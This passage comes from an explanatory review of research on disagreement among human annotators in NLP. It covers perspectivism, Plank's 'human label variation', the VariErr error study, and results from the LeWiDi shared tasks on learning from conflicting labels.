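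### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect labels from many people and then reduce them to one, by a weighted vote or even by discussion in a meeting. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels through training or testing. The simplest way is to repeat each training item once for every label it received. Soft-label training also counts as strong.

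Weak perspectivism in this sense is hard to distinguish from ordinary practice, since researchers who take a majority vote of five annotators already do most of what it requires. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey that Basile cowrote, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) instead use "weak" to mean collecting and analysing individual labels without using them to train or test models. A team that takes a vote and then deletes the individual labels could be weakly perspectivist by the 2023 definition, but not by the survey's.

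The survey also distinguishes perspectivism more firmly from related approaches. Frenda and colleagues leave out studies that use disagreement mainly to build better classifiers, among them work by Aroyo and Welty, Poesio and Plank, and concentrate on attempts to model people's points of view. The data for such attempts are often lacking, as 14 of the 21 datasets with individual labels that they list include no information about the annotators.

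The Perspectivist Data Manifesto is an online appeal to researchers not to release datasets with only aggregated labels, to promote perspectivist methods to colleagues, and to share relevant papers and data.

Much of the argument against a single label comes from Aroyo and Welty. Cabitza and colleagues start from the first two of Aroyo and Welty's seven myths and, like CrowdTruth, recommend letting annotators choose several labels or none.

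Basile's perspectivism adds a concern with power. Its proponents argue that majority voting can make the larger group's opinion look like objective advice. They want developers to give people with minority views a voice and to ask whose opinion a model relies on. For CrowdTruth's original purpose, by contrast, it hardly matters who the workers are as long as they are careful.

### More raters and harder tests

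Cabitza and colleagues admit that perspectivism needs more raters, which may be impractical in fields such as medicine. They suggest at least 12 for a yes-or-no question, to allow a statistically significant majority. With 12 raters, the vote must be at least 10–2 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, warn that the extra work could also place an undue burden on minority annotators without giving them better service in return. They suggest methods that learn from fewer labels, along with community control over the data.

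Language models can make annotation cheaper, but their labels reflect some groups' views better than others'. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) therefore uses a small number of human labels to estimate the views of different groups. This could make it cheaper to learn what a group thinks on average, but it would help less with Basile's third proposition, which requires labels from individuals.

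Testing is also harder when there is no single correct answer. Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist studies still test against majority labels, as the hate-speech experiments did. They see a deeper difficulty in that a model usually has to produce one output, and researchers have few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with the majority. A moderation filter, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up, however well it predicts what each annotator would say.

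Basile's average over annotators can also hide which annotators a model predicts poorly. If a model predicts eight annotators' labels with 90 per cent accuracy and two annotators' labels with 50 per cent, its average is still 82 per cent. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a testing framework that Basile helped to develop, reports results for individual users and for people who share a trait, as well as overall. These breakdowns address the problem well, but they don't settle which output a developer should choose when users disagree.

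### Errors that look like perspectives

Some dissenting labels are wrong. Cabitza and colleagues accept this but leave open how to separate error from subjectivity, and when that is possible. Fleisig and colleagues suggest several checks that don't penalise annotators for disagreeing with others. Researchers can include a few items with undisputed answers, record how long annotators take, or show them the same item twice to see whether they repeat their answer.

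Such checks should catch people who click at random, but they are less likely to catch a careful annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines, because she may misread them the same way every time. The polarization index has the same weakness, since it gives three people who share a misunderstanding the same score as three people who share a conviction. Frenda and colleagues describe a study that used interviews to learn how people with different characteristics annotate hate speech. Interviews are probably a better way to distinguish misunderstanding from conviction, but they would be slow for a crowd of hundreds.

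### Groups that predict individuals poorly

Perspectivists often describe annotators by age, gender or ethnicity, but Fleisig and colleagues collect evidence that these traits explain only part of the disagreement. In one hate-speech study, gender, age, education and sexual orientation were individually poor predictors. Another study found no significant gender differences across several tasks. Race did help predict disagreement about hate speech, as did social media use and whether people thought toxic content was a problem.

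More recent evidence gives demographic explanations more support. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarization in toxicity and hate-speech labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it covers, and to gender in two, including DICES. These findings are compatible with the weak predictions. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another call a comment toxic, the groups differ, but anyone who guesses a person's answer from her group will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

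Basile and his colleagues are testing how far demographic information helps language models. In *PERSEID*, Basile and Casola ask models to detect irony in Italian posts and replies, with or without the annotator's age and gender in the prompt, and score them against individual annotators' labels. Lo and colleagues also examine such prompts and the biases they may introduce. A model told that an annotator is an older woman may produce a stereotype of older women instead of her view.

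Grouping people by their answers, as in the first hate-speech experiments, avoids assumptions about demographics. But researchers can't recruit more members of a group, or say whom the resulting model represents, unless they find out what the members have in common. The Brexit study avoided this problem because the researchers knew the groups in advance.

### Whose view should count

Basile's first proposition gives equal weight to every label that reflects a real difference of opinion. Few moderators would want to give equal weight to a racist's opinion of a racist tweet. Fleisig and colleagues complain that perspectivists often leave such limits unstated. They recommend choosing openly between a "democratic" approach, in which everyone's view counts, and an "expert-driven" one, which gives more weight to some people's knowledge, including knowledge from lived experience.

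Akhtar and colleagues discuss whether to prefer the classifier trained on the labels of people whom hate speech targets or the inclusive classifier, which they say gives all perspectives an equal voice. But the inclusive rule favours flagging, because it flags a tweet whenever either group would. That suits a developer who would rather remove a harmless tweet than leave a hateful one up. A developer with the opposite priority could require both groups to agree before flagging a tweet, which on the Brexit tweets would come close to adopting the control group's view.

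## Plank's human label variation, and the joint tests with Basile and Poesio

By 2022, researchers in almost every subfield that studied conflicting labels had their own name for them. The usual term was "human uncertainty" in computer vision and "contested labels" in human–computer interaction, while linguists wrote of "hard cases". In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed "human label variation", meaning plausible variation in annotation, as one term for all of them. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. In one of the paper's examples, the question "Everything ok?" is answered with "I'm just mad at my agent". One annotator may read the answer as a yes and another as a no, and neither has to be mistaken.

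Plank attributes variation to ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement, and questions with more than one correct answer. The term "human label variation" therefore covers CrowdTruth's range of reasonable interpretations, the ambiguities that Poesio and Artstein studied, and Basile's perspectives, but not errors such as slips of attention.

The word "plausible" is important in the definition because it is weaker than "correct". Two radiologists can each give a plausible diagnosis even if only one is right, so the term fits medicine as well as offensive jokes, where Basile holds that everyone is correct. But the term doesn't help determine whether a particular 3–2 vote reflects the item or the people. Including "genuine disagreement" among the sources of variation is also a little awkward, given the reason for avoiding the word "disagreement".

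### Resolving or embracing variation

Plank divides methods into two kinds. Some resolve variation, by aggregating the labels or dropping items with low agreement. Others embrace it, by training directly on the annotators' labels or using them to enrich a gold label, as in the models with two outputs that Uma and colleagues tested. Some of the methods already described do both. CrowdTruth keeps a graded score for every label but first removes workers who disagree too much with the rest. Akhtar, Basile and Patti resolved disagreement within each group of annotators and kept it between groups.

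Plank also found at least three areas of language research with little or no overlap. Basile and others worked on subjective tasks, a second area dealt with textual entailment, and a third, around Poesio's survey and first shared task, covered both language and images. It was therefore unclear whether a method that worked for hate speech would also work for entailment.

### How many disagreements are errors?

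A definition that excludes errors is useful only if researchers can recognise them, and Plank describes this problem as largely overlooked. *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (Plank, Hovy and Søgaard, 2014) had earlier approached it through part-of-speech tagging. Annotators with linguistics degrees tagged newspaper text, transcribed speech and tweets, with 500 sentences or tweets of each kind. They used twelve broad tags and had no guidelines for hard cases.

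The annotators confused the same pairs of tags in all three kinds of text. For example, they disagreed over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Rank correlations between these patterns of confusion ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. Random slips were unlikely to produce such similar patterns, but a shared misconception could, so Plank and colleagues asked three linguists with doctorates whether each conflicting tag was plausible in its context. About 20 per cent of the conflicting annotations, or less than 2 per cent of all annotations, were real errors. When nine linguistics faculty members chose their preferred analyses for ten of the examples, they disagreed on eight.

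The 2 per cent figure is probably too low. The search for errors started from words with inconsistent tags, so it would miss a mistake that everyone made. It is also easier for a tag to be plausible than to be right. Still, the finding that most conflicts were debatable fits well with the faculty members' disagreement.

Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, used such confusions in training. They multiplied the correction for each mistake by

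weight = 1 − (probability that two annotators confuse the predicted tag with the gold tag)

A tagger that mistakes a preposition for a particle thus receives a smaller correction than one that mistakes a verb for a noun. In the main version of the tagger, this weighting raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points on three datasets outside its training data. The gain is small, but the method needed only 500 tweets with two annotators each. Because the weights describe pairs of tags, not single words or annotators, they resemble CrowdTruth's measure of label ambiguity.

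### Asking annotators to check themselves

Ten years later, Plank and another group of colleagues let annotators identify their own errors in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators labelled 500 entailment items, each with a premise and a statement. They decided whether the premise makes the statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the pairs anonymously, including their own, and made 7,732 judgments.

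Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" and later rejected that answer, so the label counts as an error. But two of the other three annotators accepted the first annotator's explanation, so "contradiction" would have counted as legitimate variation if the peers had decided.

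| Labels kept | Distinct labels across the 500 items | Average per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels their own authors still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 labels, 129 (15 per cent) were errors by the paper's own standard. The items came from a collection that included only sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so this error rate is not typical. The rise in agreement to 0.69 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since removing labels that colleagues reject will usually increase agreement. Many items kept more than one label after both kinds of check, which is a more informative result.

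The separation works best for plain slips. When an annotator withdrew an entailment or contradiction label, colleagues usually rejected it too. "Neutral" was harder, because in 92 of 153 rejected cases the annotator stood by a label that colleagues rejected. Self-checking also can't distinguish an annotator who notices a slip from one persuaded by someone else's explanation.

Outsiders found the errors hard to identify. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. A random ranking would have about 15 errors in its top 100. GPT-4's ranking had 46, the best ranking based on the other annotators' judgments had 47, and a ranking based on the votes of 100 crowd workers had 35. Even with the best methods, more than half of the top 100 labels were valid, and nearly all of these false alarms came from items with several valid labels.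 GPT-4 is now an old model, but the other annotators' result suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the task.

The second round also lets researchers compare annotators with themselves. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr as a case study for a statistical framework because VariErr's design allows separate estimates of item difficulty and consistent differences between annotators.

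### The first shared task

The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) series of shared tasks has brought three of the four groups together. In a shared task, organisers publish datasets and a scoring method, and teams compete to build the best system.

| Year | Organisers from the four groups | Tasks | Scoring | Teams submitting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Plank, Poesio and Anca Dumitrache of CrowdTruth | Part-of-speech tags, first or repeated mentions, humour, two image collections | F1 and cross-entropy | 1 |
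| 2023 | Basile, Plank, Poesio | Hate speech, Arabic misogyny, abuse of chatbots, offensive tweets | Cross-entropy, with F1 as extra information | 30 |
| 2025 | Basile, Plank, Poesio | Sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, entailment | Distance between distributions, and error on individual labels | 15 |

More than 100 groups signed up for SemEval-2021 Task 12, but only one submitted results, so Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) learned more from their own comparison systems. On the four tasks where they trained the same model on majority votes and on soft labels, soft labels improved both F1 and cross-entropy. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10H, for example, F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.70 and cross-entropy fell from 2.61 to 1.05.

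The one competing team did even better on those photographs, with an F1 of 0.77 and a cross-entropy of 0.83, although it trained on majority votes. It used a stronger image classifier and a better training procedure, which together helped more than soft labels did when everything else stayed the same.

### Soft labels against one classifier per annotator

Poesio next compared his approach with that of Basile's group. *ArMIS* (Almanea and Poesio, 2022) introduced the Arabic misogyny data that Uma and colleagues also used in 2022. The annotators of its 964 tweets were two women, who described their religious beliefs as liberal and moderate, and a man, who described his as conservative. Almanea and Poesio trained one model on soft labels, one on majority votes, and a separate classifier on each annotator's labels. They then combined the three classifiers' votes into a majority label and a distribution.

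| Training | Accuracy against majority label (%) | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Soft labels | 77.8 | 0.586 | 0.244 |
| One classifier per annotator | 78.0 | 3.662 | 0.205 |

The last two columns both compare the model's distribution with the annotators', and lower is better, but a different approach scores better in each. This is probably because three classifiers often agree, and their votes then give one label a probability of 1 and the other 0. If even one human annotator chose the other label, cross-entropy becomes very large. Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, so a few overconfident answers affect it less. The two approaches differ in accuracy by less than one tweet in a test set of 145. None of these measures shows whether the separate classifiers predict the right person's answer, which is the main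 reason to build them.

The panel is too small to show how belief affects judgments. The liberal woman called 311 tweets misogynistic, the moderate woman 448 and the conservative man 424. Almanea and Poesio found a highly significant difference between the two women and none between the moderate woman and the man, and they suggest that belief matters more than gender. But with only one person for each level of belief, a significant result shows only that those individuals label differently, which could be due to any other difference between them.

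In a follow-up, they asked 32 people to label 11 especially controversial tweets. The five liberals chose "misogynistic" 80 per cent of the time, the 24 moderates 72 per cent and the three conservatives 39 per cent. In the original panel, the liberal had used that label least. The reversal could come from the choice of tweets, and three conservatives is a very small sample, but it is still hard to treat the first liberal as representative of liberals. The dataset is better suited to testing whether a model can learn three particular people's labelling habits.

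### The 2023 edition turns to subjective tasks

The second LeWiDi, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), used four datasets, including ArMIS and Basile's Brexit tweets. The organisers didn't assume that a true label exists for such tasks, so they made cross-entropy the main score.

Almost all the systems were trained directly on conflicting labels. The top two used soft labels, but so did some of the worst, which again suggests that the rest of the system matters a lot. The seven best teams never published full descriptions of their systems, so it's hard to say why they did well. Several teams trained a separate model for each annotator on the Brexit and ArMIS data, where the same people (six for Brexit, three for ArMIS) had labelled every item. This was impractical for the offensive tweets, which had more than 800 annotators who each labelled fewer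 than 70 tweets on average.

One team, iLab, took a strongly perspectivist approach and gave each annotator a separate output in its model, which it argued protects minority voices. It finished 20th, but systems were ranked by how closely they matched the overall distribution, with no credit for tracking who held which view.

Another weakness of cross-entropy is that datasets with more disagreement get worse scores, because even a perfect prediction scores 0.69 on an evenly split yes-or-no item and 0 on a unanimous one. In ArMIS, annotators split 2–1 on 35 per cent of the tweets, and a perfect system would score about 0.22 if they split at the same rate on the test tweets. The best team scored 0.469, so comparing its score with zero would overstate how far it was from perfect.

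F1 also had a problem, because it relies on hard labels, which mean little when votes are almost evenly divided. On items where neither label had a clear majority, the 14 best submissions gave the "wrong" hard label 46 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

### A common workshop

The 2025 edition took place at NLPerspectives, a workshop on perspectivist methods. Basile co-edited the proceedings of the first workshop (Marseille, 2022) with Alexandra Uma, a frequent co-author of Poesio's, and others. According to the *Proceedings of NLPerspectives* (2024), Basile also co-organised the third workshop, and Poesio served on its programme committee.

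Aroyo co-wrote two papers at that third workshop, neither with Basile, Plank or Poesio. One examines how raters' combined demographic traits relate to their judgments of chatbot safety. The other, by Parrish, Hao, Laszlo and Aroyo, concerns image labels. Plank had used "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example of a question on which people agree, but Parrish and colleagues found that people can disagree about it, for instance over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Their images came from a contest to find mistakes by vision models, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Parrish and colleagues trace ambiguity to the image, the rater's background and the definition of the task, a much broader account than CrowdTruth's early focus on the item.

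Dumitrache, who co-authored CrowdTruth with Aroyo and Welty, helped to organise the 2021 edition of LeWiDi and is the most direct link between the two projects. Neither Aroyo nor Welty helped to organise any of the three LeWiDi editions.

### Scoring distributions and individuals separately

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, split the competition into two tasks. In the first, a system predicts the distribution of labels for an item. In the second, it receives an annotator's identifier and predicts that person's label.

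Suppose four annotators answer 1, 1, 0, 0 and a model predicts 0, 0, 1, 1. Both distributions are half ones and half zeros, so the model scores perfectly on the first task, but it gets every annotator wrong on the second. A model that predicts every annotator correctly must also get the distribution right. A model that gives all four the same answer can get at most two right.

The organisers replaced cross-entropy with simpler distances. For irony and entailment, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. Sarcasm and paraphrase have numerical scales, so they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far probability has to move along the scale. If everyone rates a reply 2 for sarcasm, a model that confidently predicts 3 is off by 1, and one that confidently predicts 6 is off by 4. Manhattan distance would penalise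 both mistakes equally. They scored predictions of individual labels by the share of wrong answers or, on the numerical scales, by the average distance from the right answer as a fraction of the scale.

The table gives the top three teams and two baselines. In each cell, the first figure is the distribution score and the second is the error on individuals. Lower is better for both. The distribution scores are not comparable across datasets.

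| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 / 0.156 | 0.422 / 0.289 | 1.200 / 0.119 | 0.449 / 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 / 0.172 | 0.469 / 0.300 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.382 / 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.835 / 0.228 | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 0.233 / 0.124 |
| Most frequent answer | 1.170 / 0.239 | 0.518 / 0.316 | 3.231 / 0.362 | 0.595 / 0.345 |
| Random answer | 1.543 / 0.352 | 0.687 / 0.499 | 3.350 / 0.367 | 0.676 / 0.497 |

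The leading systems clearly beat the baselines on distributions. Predicting individual annotators' labels was much harder for irony, where 506 people had labelled items in nine languages. A baseline that always gave the most frequent answer was wrong 31.6 per cent of the time, and only Opt-ICL did significantly better, at 28.9 per cent. Results were far better for paraphrase and entailment, where the same four people had labelled all 500 items. But there the three leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack and which can come close to stating the label.

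The entailment data come from VariErr's first round, which includes answers that the annotators later withdrew. When they checked their original explanations, the annotators rejected about one in nine of their own. The competition therefore rewarded systems partly for predicting answers that VariErr classifies as errors.

All three leading teams predicted individual annotators' labels first and derived the distributions from those predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues infer from this that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. That may be right, but the teams also differed in their models and training data, and two specialised systems did equally well without modelling annotators. PromotionGo tied for first place on the distribution of irony labels with no explicit information about annotators. Uncertain (Mis)Takes, which had a language model write 128 explanations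 for each item and measured how far they diverged, tied for first on entailment distributions. The item alone can therefore predict much of how a vote will split.

Past answers were more useful than demographic traits for predicting an individual annotator's labels. Opt-ICL put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into the language model's prompt. This produced large gains, while adding demographic information made almost no difference. A smaller model from the McMaster team benefited from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity. Demographics may therefore be most useful to systems that make less use of a person's earlier answers.

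Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people. A moderation system would constantly have to make predictions for users with no labelling history, and Opt-ICL would lack its most useful source of information for them.
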